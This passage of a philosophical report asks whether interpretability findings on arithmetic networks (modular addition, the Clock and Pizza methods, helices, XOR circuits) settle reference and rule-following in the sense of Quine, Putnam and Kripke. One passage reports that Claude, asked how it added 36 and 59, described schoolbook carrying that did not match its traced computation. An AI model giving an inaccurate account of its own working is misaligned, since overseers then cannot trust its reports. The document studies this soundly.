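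The ablations are stronger evidence, because they test whether the network uses these patterns. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, and removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only those five reduced the error by 70 per cent. The researchers also found ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the cosine and sine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the error. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by rating all 113 answers equally likely.

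### Same answers, different calculations

Nanda and colleagues learned something from the network's internals that its answers did not show. Between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the training data, the network's error hardly changed on either the training pairs or the unseen ones. But when they measured how well it performed with only the five frequencies, and how well it performed without them, they found that it was gradually replacing its memorised answers with the trigonometric method.

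Two fully trained networks can also differ inside while giving the same answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and described two methods in *The Clock and the Pizza*. The "Clock" method adds angles, as above. The "Pizza" method finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from 3 to 9. Each possible sum has its own line, so a network can find the sum by identifying which line the midpoint is on.

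This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still produce a weak signal. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The two methods give different scores at frequency k, with w = 2πk/59:

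- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention (the part that moves information between tokens) they held constant. Both learned the task perfectly. They then calculated how the scores would respond to small changes in the position of each input number. The responses to the two inputs were 99 per cent similar in the constant-attention network, as the Pizza method predicts, and 33 per cent similar in the standard one. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula 75 per cent.

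Some of this evidence comes from the scores, which are outputs. A linguist who recorded only assent and dissent would miss it, but Quine also lets his linguist note stammering, and a low score is a little like a hesitant answer. To measure the responses to small changes in an input's position, however, the investigator has to intervene inside the network.

Whether the standard transformer uses the Clock method is now in dispute. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as Zhong and colleagues' own models. They found that the first layer of hidden units in both kinds of transformer forms the flat disc that comes from adding two positions on a circle. They conclude that the Clock method is possible but does not arise naturally. They also trained a network that receives the two positions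 side by side, and its first layer forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two numbers separate. They regard the disc as a flattened torus and count all these networks as one family. Even on their view, networks that give the same answers can differ in whether their first layer keeps the two numbers separate, and this difference can be found only by looking inside them.

### Doubling every number

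Knowing how the network calculates does not tell an investigator which number each token stands for. The following example is original to this report. Suppose every token stands for twice its usual number, modulo 113. The token "3" then stands for 6, "4" stands for 8, and "60" stands for 7, because 120 − 113 = 7.

| The network's output | Usual reading | Doubled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "3 + 4 = 7" | 3 + 4 = 7, true | 6 + 8 = 14, true |
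| "60 + 70 = 17" | 60 + 70 = 17, true | 7 + 27 = 34, true |
| "1 + 1 = 3", if it made a mistake | 1 + 1 = 3, false | 2 + 2 = 6, false |

Doubling every number modulo 113 keeps true equations true and false ones false, because a + b = c exactly when 2a + 2b = 2c.

The doubled reading fits the inside of the network equally well. At frequency 14, the token "3" sits 3 × 14 = 42 small steps round the circle, each of them 1/113 of a full turn. An investigator who takes that token to stand for 6 will also find it 42 steps round, and will say that the frequency is 7, because 6 × 7 = 42. She will rename the other frequencies as well. (Frequencies k and 113 − k count as the same, since they differ only in the direction of travel round the circle.)

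| Usual reading | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled reading | 7 | 39 | 36 | 21 | 26 |

The doubled reading changes no weight or activation. If one investigator removes "frequency 14" and the other removes "frequency 7", they set the same numbers to zero and see the same rise in error. Every experiment by Nanda and colleagues gives the same result under the doubled reading, with different names for the frequencies.

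Doubling is one of exactly 112 renumberings that preserve addition, including the usual numbering. Multiplying every number by any m from 1 to 112 preserves addition because ma + mb = m(a + b), and m = 1 gives the usual numbering. Two tokens never get the same number, because 113 is prime. If ma and mb are equal modulo 113, then 113 divides m(a − b), which is possible only if a = b. No other renumbering preserves addition, because if 1 becomes m, then 2, which is 1 + 1, must become 2m, 3 must become 3m, and so on.

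Quine could not point to two complete rival translation manuals for a real language. The network's language has only 113 names and one operation, but there are 112 such manuals for it. They would fit equally well whatever the network did, because each equation it produced would be true under all 112 manuals or false under all of them. This would hold even if someone scrambled its weights.

An investigator who wants the most convenient reading could choose a renumbering that turns one of this network's five frequencies into 1, the simplest wave, but no renumbering can do this for more than one of them. Multiplying by 14, for example, turns frequency 14 into frequency 1. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, use renumberings of this kind, which they call remapping, to compare hidden units that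 have different frequencies.

The network's training history does not rule out the renumbering either. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the training of simpler networks that add modulo 23. Each hidden unit starts with a mix of several frequencies, and the random starting weights determine which one comes to dominate during training. Someone who doubled all the numbers would describe the same process but give the dominant frequency a different name. In the paper's example, the 512 hidden units together cover all 11 possible frequencies, so even the list of frequencies would be the same after doubling.

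The researchers meant the token "3" to stand for three, which is a good reason to prefer the usual reading, but nobody could discover their intention from the weights.

### Permuting the predicates too

All 112 readings take "plus" to mean addition. Quine's proxy functions are more general, because they can change what the predicates mean as well as what the names refer to. One of his examples replaces each thing with its cosmic complement, which is the whole universe apart from that thing. "Rover" then refers to Rover's complement, and "is a dog" is true of the complements of dogs, so "Rover is a dog" is still true.

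Putnam proved a general theorem of this sort in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). The basic proof starts with an interpretation that assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate, and with any permutation π, a one-to-one mapping of the objects onto themselves. In the new interpretation, a name that referred to x refers to π(x), and a predicate that was true of x is true of π(x). Predicates that relate several objects are reinterpreted in the same way.

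1. "c is F" keeps its truth value, because π(x) is in the new set for F exactly when x was in the old one.
2. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values, because these depend only on the truth values of their parts.
3. "Everything is F" keeps its truth value, because π reaches every object exactly once, so checking every π(x) is the same as checking every x.

Longer sentences are built from these, so they keep their truth values too. Putnam extended the result to possible worlds. In one of his examples, the referents of "cat" and "mat" vary between worlds, and in some worlds "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. He chooses the referents so that "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same worlds as before.

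The network's tokens can be permuted in this way as well. Let "3" stand for 4 and "4" stand for 3, and leave the other tokens alone. If "plus" still means addition, "1 + 2 = 3" is now false, because it means that 1 and 2 make 4. So the new interpretation takes "plus" to mean a different operation, swap-plus, which exchanges 3 and 4 in its inputs, adds them, and exchanges 3 and 4 in the result. Swap-plus takes 1 and 2 to 4, and every other true equation comes out true too. (Whether a network's calculations can show that "plus" means addition rather than Saul Kripke's "quus", which differs from it only for large numbers, is a separate question.)

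*Note on a Theorem of Putnam's* (Barr, 1997) corrects Putnam's stronger claim that any relation that holds between some things and not others can be exchanged for a different relation without affecting the truth of any sentence. Ed Keenan noticed that this is wrong for finite collections. With only two objects, for instance, no other relation can replace identity. Barr proved that the claim is right for infinite collections. The network has a finite collection of numbers, but the correction does not fix what its tokens refer to, because any permutation that moves a number changes which number some token names, even if a relation such as identity stays the same.

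Swapping hidden units is different from both kinds of reinterpretation. If an engineer exchanges two units in the hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still gives the same output for every input, but she has changed the network by moving some of its numbers. An investigator who had labelled one of the units could find it again by its connections and give it the same label, so the swap would not give him a second interpretation to choose from.

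| | Renumbering | Permutation that changes "plus" | Swapping hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the number each token names | the number each token names, and the meaning of "plus" | the order of the units |
| The network's weights | the same | the same | rearranged |
| Number of possibilities | 112 | 113!, less those 112 | 512! |

Here 113! is 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 113, a number with 185 digits.

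### Adding multiplication

One reply is that the network's language is too limited to be a fair test. If the network also multiplied, using the same tokens, its products would rule out doubling, because "3 × 4 = 12" would mean 6 × 8 = 24, which is false. In general, multiplying every number by m turns a × b into m² × ab, but the token for the answer would stand for m × ab. These agree for all a and b only if m = 1, so only the usual reading of the 112 would remain.

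A network that only multiplied would have the same problem as one that only adds. Replacing every number with its cube, for example, turns 2 × 3 = 6 into 8 × 27 = 103, which is also true modulo 113. This is one of 48 renumberings that preserve multiplication. They exist because every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), named for this link between the two operations, extends the earlier work on addition to a transformer that multiplies.

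Combining addition with multiplication solves the renumbering problem, but the evidence needed is behavioural. Quine's linguist could get it by asking for products as well as sums.

Teaching the network multiplication as well does not rule out permutations that change what the predicates mean. If "3" refers to 4 and "4" refers to 3, "plus" and "times" can both be reinterpreted to match, so that every sum and product stays true. Putnam's proof applies to all the operations at once, however many the network learns.

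### Natural properties

Lewis (1984) explains the difficulty in *Putnam's Paradox* by considering how words get their reference. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders because the other words in the description already refer to things. But if every word got its reference at once, on the rule that words refer to whatever makes our whole theory true, almost any world would contain countless sets of referents that satisfy the rule. The network's tokens are in a similar position if they stand for whatever makes its sums correct.

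Lewis concludes that something else must limit what words can refer to. He prefers a suggestion that G. H. Merrill made to realists, though Merrill was not one himself. Most collections of things are arbitrary, and only a few match real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis thinks words tend to refer to these natural collections. He treats naturalness as a matter of degree, so silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and metal things a more natural class than green things. The best interpretation balances making our theory true against choosing natural referents.

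Lewis's proposal gives some reason to prefer addition to swap-plus, which has a pointless exception. Someone who grew up with swap-plus could describe addition as the operation with the exception. Lewis would answer that naturalness does not depend on which words we learned first, but a follower of Quine need not accept that answer.

The proposal does not help choose among the 112 renumberings, because they all use ordinary numbers and ordinary addition. Under addition modulo 113, 1 and 2 are equally natural, because repeatedly adding either one to 0 eventually reaches every number. Only 0 has a special role, and all 112 renumberings leave it in place. Williams (2005) defends Lewis's proposal against the charge that it is ad hoc, but argues that it has severe limitations for other reasons.

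### "Just more theory"

Putnam argued that any extra constraint proposed to fix reference would itself need interpreting. In *Models and Reality* (1980), he argued that all our beliefs and measurements together do not single out one intended interpretation. He relied on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which implies that if a theory has an interpretation, it has one with only countably many things, even if the theory is about uncountably many. To the objection that we also know what we would observe in other circumstances, he replied that statements about what would happen need interpreting too, so they cannot fix the interpretation of everything else.

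Putnam treated other constraints in the same way. If a philosopher says that a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to it, he replies that her statement is just more theory. We can add it to everything else we believe, and then reinterpret "causal relation" along with all the other words so that the whole collection is still true.

Lewis answers that the philosopher was asking for an interpretation that obeys the constraint, not just one that makes her statement of it true. If reference requires a certain causal relation, then an interpretation is wrong when that relation does not hold, even if it makes the sentence "The right causal relation holds" true. Suppose a token refers to the number the network's makers meant it to stand for. Under the doubled reading, someone could reinterpret "meant" so that the sentence "The makers meant '3' to stand for this number" is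 true of 6. But the makers would still have meant three, so the doubled reading would still be wrong.

Lewis admits that this will not silence a determined sceptic, who can ask what fixes the reference of the words in each answer he gives. He thinks the sceptic can win the argument this way and still be mistaken, because the constraint could help fix reference even if nobody can describe it without begging the question. Lewis also rejects the common view that we make a theory of reference true by deciding to use words in a certain way, which he sees as a more serious reason why Putnam's reply is tempting. If that view were true, every constraint would come from something we say or think, and Putnam would be right to call it more theory.

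Lewis is right that obeying a constraint is different from believing a statement about it, but this does not establish that any such constraint exists. He thinks one does because he finds Putnam's conclusion incredible, and Quine accepts much of what Lewis finds incredible. On George's reading, Quine would also deny that reference is a relation in nature for a constraint to describe. Even if there is such a constraint, an investigator could not tell from the adding network's internals alone which number "3" names. The weights and activations are the same on all 112 readings, so the constraint would have to involve something outside the network, such as what its makers intended.

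## Whether a mechanism for addition shows that "plus" is the rule

Renumbering the tokens of the network that adds modulo 113 changes which numbers they name, but "plus" still means addition. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a doubt about what "plus" means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke was presenting Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. If the doubt is sound, someone could understand every step of an adding mechanism and still be unable to say what makes it a mechanism for adding.

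### Plus and quus

Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. A friend asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. He says that she has always meant "quus", which Sider's handout *Kripke on Wittgenstein* defines as follows:

- If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y is 5.

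Her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The number 57 is not special, because the sceptic can always choose a number larger than any she has dealt with. She may say she is following the same rule as before, but he is asking which rule that was. If she says she adds by counting two heaps of marbles together, he will offer a similar rival meaning for "count".

Nobody seriously thinks she meant quus, but the sceptic asks what makes her so sure that she didn't, as Verheggen explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Kripke lets her cite any fact about her mind or brain in reply, whereas Quine allowed only behaviour. The choice between the two meanings also affects which sentences are true, unlike the choice between Quine's rival translation manuals. For example, "68 + 57 = 125" is true if "plus" means addition and false if it means quus.

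She might reply that she was disposed all along to answer 125. Kripke objects that a disposition settles what she will answer, but not what she should answer. If she tends to forget to carry when she is tired, she would then say 115, and she would be wrong. To say that she means plus is to say that she should answer 125, whatever she actually says. A neurologist who could predict all her answers would therefore not have answered the sceptic.

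### Kripke on machines

An adding machine might seem to avoid the problem, since its gears or circuits determine its output for 68 and 57. Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote in his book and in a 1984 lecture. Burgess (2016) explains the lecture in *Kripke on Functionalism*.

Kripke points out that every real machine is finite. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can add numbers of any length if it receives them digit by digit, because it only has to remember the carry. But no such machine can multiply every pair of numbers. Burgess illustrates the difficulty with "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some enormous limit and zero for anything larger. If the limit exceeds the number of particles in the visible universe, no machine will ever receive an input for which multiplication and nultiplication give different results. Neural networks are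 finite too. A language model accepts only a limited amount of text at once, so some sums are too long to give it.

Machines also break down, so anyone who says that a machine multiplies if it would give the right product whenever nothing went wrong has to explain what counts as "going wrong". A neural network has an advantage over a brain here, because its weights fix an output for every input. An engineer who suspects a faulty chip can run the same weights on another chip and compare the outputs. But this only identifies departures from the weights, and a language model can give a wrong sum even when the chip carries out every step correctly.

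Burgess thinks Kripke's most important point is that malfunctioning is not a physical property. Whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on which program it is supposed to be running. In *Kripke contra computationalism*, Feser (2012) applies this to a machine that suddenly outputs "5" for a large sum. If the machine was running a program for quus, it worked perfectly, even though we would want to say that it had malfunctioned.

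We seldom notice this because we usually know who built a machine and why. Kripke asks us to imagine one that fell from the sky. The equivalent for a network would be a file of weights found with no documentation. An investigator could run the network and trace every calculation, but the calculations would be the same whether its makers had wanted addition or something else.

### Testing every pair

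The modulo 113 network accepts only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so an investigator can test them all. For 68 and 57, a network that adds should output 12, since 125 − 113 = 12, and one that computes quus should output 5. Once she has tested every pair, the sceptic cannot claim that there might be an exception among untested pairs. He also cannot say that the network might give different outputs next week, because its weights stay the same and its calculation involves no chance.

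Looking inside the network also gave some reason to expect it to output sums before anyone tested every pair. The training data left most pairs open, much as the woman's past sums left 68 + 57 open. But the method of adding angles has no step that checks whether a number has reached 57. A network that computed quus would need an extra calculation to make the exception, and a researcher could search for it. Such evidence is more valuable when a network accepts too many inputs to test.

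Testing all 12,769 pairs of inputs does not show whether the answers belong to a more general rule. Addition modulo 113 is also defined for 113, 114 and every larger number, but the network has no tokens for them. A rule that agrees with addition for numbers up to 112 and gives 5 for anything larger also fits all the network's answers. One could reasonably say that the network follows neither general rule and merely has a finite table of answers. It would be much harder to say that about a person who understands "plus".

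The investigator also cannot determine from a complete list of answers which of them are correct. Suppose she had found 12,768 answers that match addition and one that does not, "68 + 57 = 5". From the same list, she could report either that the network adds and makes one mistake, or that it computes without error a function that differs from addition for that one pair of numbers.

### A damaged network

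Suppose the network works properly until someone makes a mistake in copying it. The mistake shifts the output weights by one place, so that the token "8" gets the weights that belonged to "7", "9" gets those that belonged to "8", and so on, with "0" getting those that belonged to "112". Every answer is now one too high, and the network outputs "3 + 4 = 8". There are at least three ways to describe the miscopied network.

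| Description of the damaged network | What "3 + 4 = 8" means | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| It adds, but badly | 3 + 4 = 8 | no |
| It computes a + b + 1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | yes |
| It adds, and each token names one more than its usual number | 4 + 5 = 9 | yes |

Under the first description, the network gets all 12,769 pairs wrong, and under the other two it gets them all right. The last description works because (a + 1) + (b + 1) is always one more than a + b + 1. Under that numbering, the original network was faulty, since its "3 + 4 = 7" meant 4 + 5 = 8, and the copying error corrected it.

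An investigator with both copies could find exactly which weights had changed. But a change in the weights is not necessarily damage, since training also changes them. A developer who wanted a network to compute a + b + 1 could have made the same edit on purpose, and the network would then be working as intended.

An undamaged network can also depart from addition. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer, studied by Quirke and Barez, that adds five-digit numbers but fails on rare problems such as 77778 + 22222. To get the correct answer, 100000, the network has to carry a 1 through all five digits. Its method can be described as flawed addition, or as a different function, much like addition, in which carries do not travel far. Like quus, this function agrees with addition on nearly every problem a casual tester would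 try.

### How language models add

Large language models learn to add from ordinary text, without anyone designing a method for them. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of its Transformer Circuits Thread. The model uses two paths at once:

- An approximate path combines "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" and produces "the sum is near 92".
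- An exact path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and produces "the sum ends in 5".

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. The feature for adding a final 6 and a final 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one, the model was predicting the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two final 9s, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

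The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. They attribute the difference between this reply and how Claude calculated the sum to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations but learned to calculate them separately. Burgess wrote in 2016 that you can't ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying. People can now ask, but this example gives them reason to distrust what a model reports about its own calculations. Even an accurate reply would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who would ask what the model meant by "added".

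*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three open models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1-8B 98 per cent. The models arrange numbers on a helix, or coil. Distance along the coil corresponds to a number's size, and position around it repeats at regular intervals. The full arrangement combines coils that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

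To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum and replaced the first number's activation with a different number's position on the helix. This raised the score of the new sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activation for that different number. Layers 14 to 18 mostly build a helix position for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They regard this as a version of the Clock method that Nanda and colleagues described for the modulo 113 network, but they could not isolate how the middle layers combine the two numbers.

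Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached an apparently different conclusion about some of the same models. They say that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers a little more likely. For 226 − 68, for example, one hidden unit responds to results between 150 and 180, and others respond to properties such as an even first number. Together, these units favour 158. The researchers could assign one or more of these rules to 91 per cent of the most important units. Switching off the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent.

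These studies largely describe the same calculation at different levels. A unit that responds when the sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, and it also picks out one position on the coil that repeats every ten numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes an addition module that calculates separately on several circles. For 6 + 8, it finds that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 10. These remainders fit 4, 14 and 24, so a network also needs some indication of the sum's size. Claude's approximate path provides one, and the length of the helix could too.

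The researchers disagree about whether the parts make up one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues think features like the helix are only part of a more complicated mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock method may be one of several in use, and they found weaker evidence for it in Llama than in GPT-J. The studies also cover different models, and Nikankin and colleagues examined subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition.

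GPT-J's mistakes show why the choice of description matters. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent are 10 too low and 27.9 per cent are 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that it was failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the final digits required a carry. They concluded that GPT-J goes wrong when turning the helix position into an answer, because it also gives high scores to numbers 10 above and below the right one. This is a good explanation of how the wrong answers arise, but the researchers call them wrong because they were already comparing GPT-J with addition. Someone who defined GPT-J's function by its outputs would say that it perfectly computes a nameless function that differs from addition on 1,950 of the 10,000 problems.

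### Accuracy on longer numbers

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to tests of language models. They compare a model's training data to the woman's past sums. If the model also does well on new sums, the list of sums is longer but still finite, and many rules still fit it. They conclude that such tests cannot establish that the model has acquired the rule.

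Six open models were trained further on adding numbers with up to a fixed number of digits, then tested on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. In some runs, the models had added components or training signals that gave them extra information about numbers and their digits.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer, with extra numerical information |
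|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% | 8.2% |

Marking which column each digit belonged to helped more, raising Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer to 34.2 per cent. The marks contained no information about how to carry, so the model had learned something about addition that it could apply to longer numbers once the digits were lined up.

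Barman and colleagues also looked inside Llama-3.2-1B, using sums of numbers up to 999. After ordinary training, a probe could recover the last digit of the sum only 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With the extra numerical information, it succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time, but the model still failed on much longer numbers. An investigator who found the last digit so clearly represented could easily have expected the model to do better.

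The collapse in the table applies to six open models with at most seven billion parameters, which had to answer directly, so it is not evidence about today's leading models or about a model that can use a calculator. Some larger open models took a related test, in which the prompt spelled out a procedure for adding column by column. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, accuracy fell from 90 to 39 per cent for Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, and from 82 per cent to zero for Llama-3.1-70B. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit answers came with correct working. For 55900 + 40560, Qwen wrote only zeros as its running result and then gave the right answer, 96460.

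These failures are evidence about what the models can do, but they don't strengthen Kripke's argument. The same sceptical question would arise about a model that added thousand-digit numbers perfectly. A model whose accuracy collapses has failed to follow the rule only if the rule was addition, and Barman and colleagues can say the rule was addition because they chose the task.

They also discuss the reply that a trained model has a disposition to add, since training gives it a probability for each possible next token, even in contexts absent from its training data. They answer that the sceptic can ask how anyone knows this is a disposition to add rather than to compute quus. That is a fair question about a person, whose dispositions we have to infer from a sample of answers. It is less of a problem for a network with readable weights, because an investigator can calculate its answer to any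 sum it can accept. Kripke's objection about mistakes is harder to avoid. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, is disposed to get 18-digit sums wrong, and that disposition doesn't make its answers right.

### What could make an answer wrong

The training objective doesn't give us a standard for correct addition. Training penalised the modulo 113 network only for its errors on the training pairs, so a network that answered "5" for every other pair could have avoided those penalties just as well. A language model's objective rewards it for predicting text, so if people usually get a certain sum wrong, the best prediction is their wrong answer. Burgess makes a similar point about evolution. Animals whose hearts pump blood well tend to survive, but without a designer this doesn't make pumping blood the purpose of a heart.

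The designers of a network do have purposes. Nanda and colleagues wanted their network to add, so they could call "3 + 4 = 8" a mistake, just as the owner of a pocket calculator could. This is a good way to decide whether a machine is broken, but it doesn't answer Kripke. The designers learned "plus" from a finite number of examples, so the sceptic can ask what makes it true that they meant addition.

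Kripke's answer appeals to a community's practice. We say that someone means plus if her answers generally agree with ours and she accepts correction when they don't. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) similarly defines a symbol as the rendering of a social norm. This account suits language models fairly well, since they learn their words from people and use them with people. Barman and colleagues object that a test compares a model only with a fixed record of past judgements, whereas a speaker takes part in a practice where others continue to correct her. A more serious difficulty is that a whole community can be wrong. If everyone made the same slip in a long sum, the answer would still be wrong, but if the standard is whatever the community accepts, it is hard to see why.

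The remaining candidate for the standard is the method that the network itself roughly follows. An investigator could work out this method, ignoring the noise, and count any departure from it as an error. Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others might help, because addition seems more natural than quus. Burgess compares this to cutting a diamond, where the cutter's taps are few and imprecise but the crystal splits along a plane that was already there. But Burgess finds the suggestion incredible, and Kripke complained that nobody had worked out the measure of simplicity that such replies need.

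Even with a good measure of simplicity, the investigator would have to decide which parts of the network to treat as noise. In the damaged network, the shifted weights could be a fault in a method for computing a + b, or the last step of a nearly as simple method for computing a + b + 1. GPT-J's tendency to give answers that are 10 too low is as much a part of its mechanism as the helix. The investigator can call this tendency a fault because people want GPT-J to give correct sums, but that standard comes from those people, not from the mechanism.

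## Networks that fit several algorithms at once

Researchers tested the claim that the modulo 113 network adds angles, and accepted it because it passed. If a different account could pass the same tests, a complete record of a network's weights and activations might not settle even which steps the network goes through.

Researchers have examined this possibility most thoroughly in small networks that compute XOR ("exclusive or"). XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

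### Two readings of one small network

Suppose a network has two hidden units, which compute the following from inputs x and y:

- Unit 1: 0.8x − 0.8y + 0.2
- Unit 2: 0.8y − 0.8x + 0.2

A unit outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network adds the two activations and answers 1 if the total is above 0.7.

| x | y | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
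| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

An investigator who describes this network as a logic circuit has to decide which activations count as "true" and which as "false". Treating 1 as true and 0 as false seems natural, but 0.2 could count as either.

| | First reading: 0.2 is false | Second reading: 0.2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | x and not y | x or not y |
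| Unit 2 | y and not x | y or not x |
| Final step | answer 1 if either unit is true | answer 1 unless both units are true |

When both inputs are 1, both units are at 0.2. The units are both false on the first reading and both true on the second, and the answer is 0 either way. Both readings also give the right answer for the other three pairs of inputs. But unit 1 is true for one pair of inputs on the first reading and for three pairs on the second.

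### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for rival explanations of trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly.

They first looked for circuits by deleting some of the network's units and connections, running what was left as a separate network, and keeping it if it still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 such circuits. They then looked for ways to divide each unit's activations into 0s and 1s so that every unit acted as a logic gate on the units before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or about 45,500 in all.

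They also started from algorithms. They counted 56 ways to build XOR out of "and", "or" and "not" in at most three layers. They took two of these and searched the network for groups of units that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to place one of the two algorithms in the network, including at least one for each.

When the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

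The researchers could not search a large network exhaustively, but they trained a bigger network than before to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is broad enough to cover explanations that are both correct, since a network might contain two copies of an algorithm. The number of explanations that meet the definition therefore doesn't show how many of them conflict.

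### Swapping values between runs

Searching for placements of an algorithm involves a stricter test than checking the network's ordinary answers. The test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, on which a network implements an algorithm if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Researchers make these changes with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. In the two-unit network, one such intervention goes as follows:

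1. The investigator chooses a step of the algorithm and the part of the network that is supposed to carry it out. Here she chooses unit 1.
2. She runs the network on a base input, 0 and 0, and on a source input, 1 and 0. Unit 1 is at 0.2 in the base run and at 1 in the source run.
3. She repeats the base run with unit 1 set to 1. Unit 2 stays at 0.2, so the total is 1.2 and the network answers 1.
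4. She makes the same change in the algorithm. On the first reading, unit 1 goes from false to true, so the answer should be 1. On the second reading, unit 1 was already true, so both units are still true and the answer should be 0.
5. She repeats this for other pairs of inputs and records how often the algorithm and the network agree. The result is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source for swapping unit 1. The first reading gives the right answer for all 16, and the second for only 6. The swaps can distinguish the two readings because they put the network into states that no input produces, such as unit 1 at 1 and unit 2 at 0.2.

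More than one explanation can pass the swap test. All 159 placements that Méloux and colleagues found scored 100 per cent on it. The two-unit network shows one way this can happen. An investigator could treat both units as a single variable that holds the answer. If she swaps both activations at once, the network always gives the source input's answer, so this description passes too. It is less detailed than the first reading but doesn't contradict it.

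### Alignment maps without limits

In a larger network, a step of the algorithm may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into a new set of values. They swap some of these values, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. They usually use only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

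Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if any reversible map is allowed. Any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

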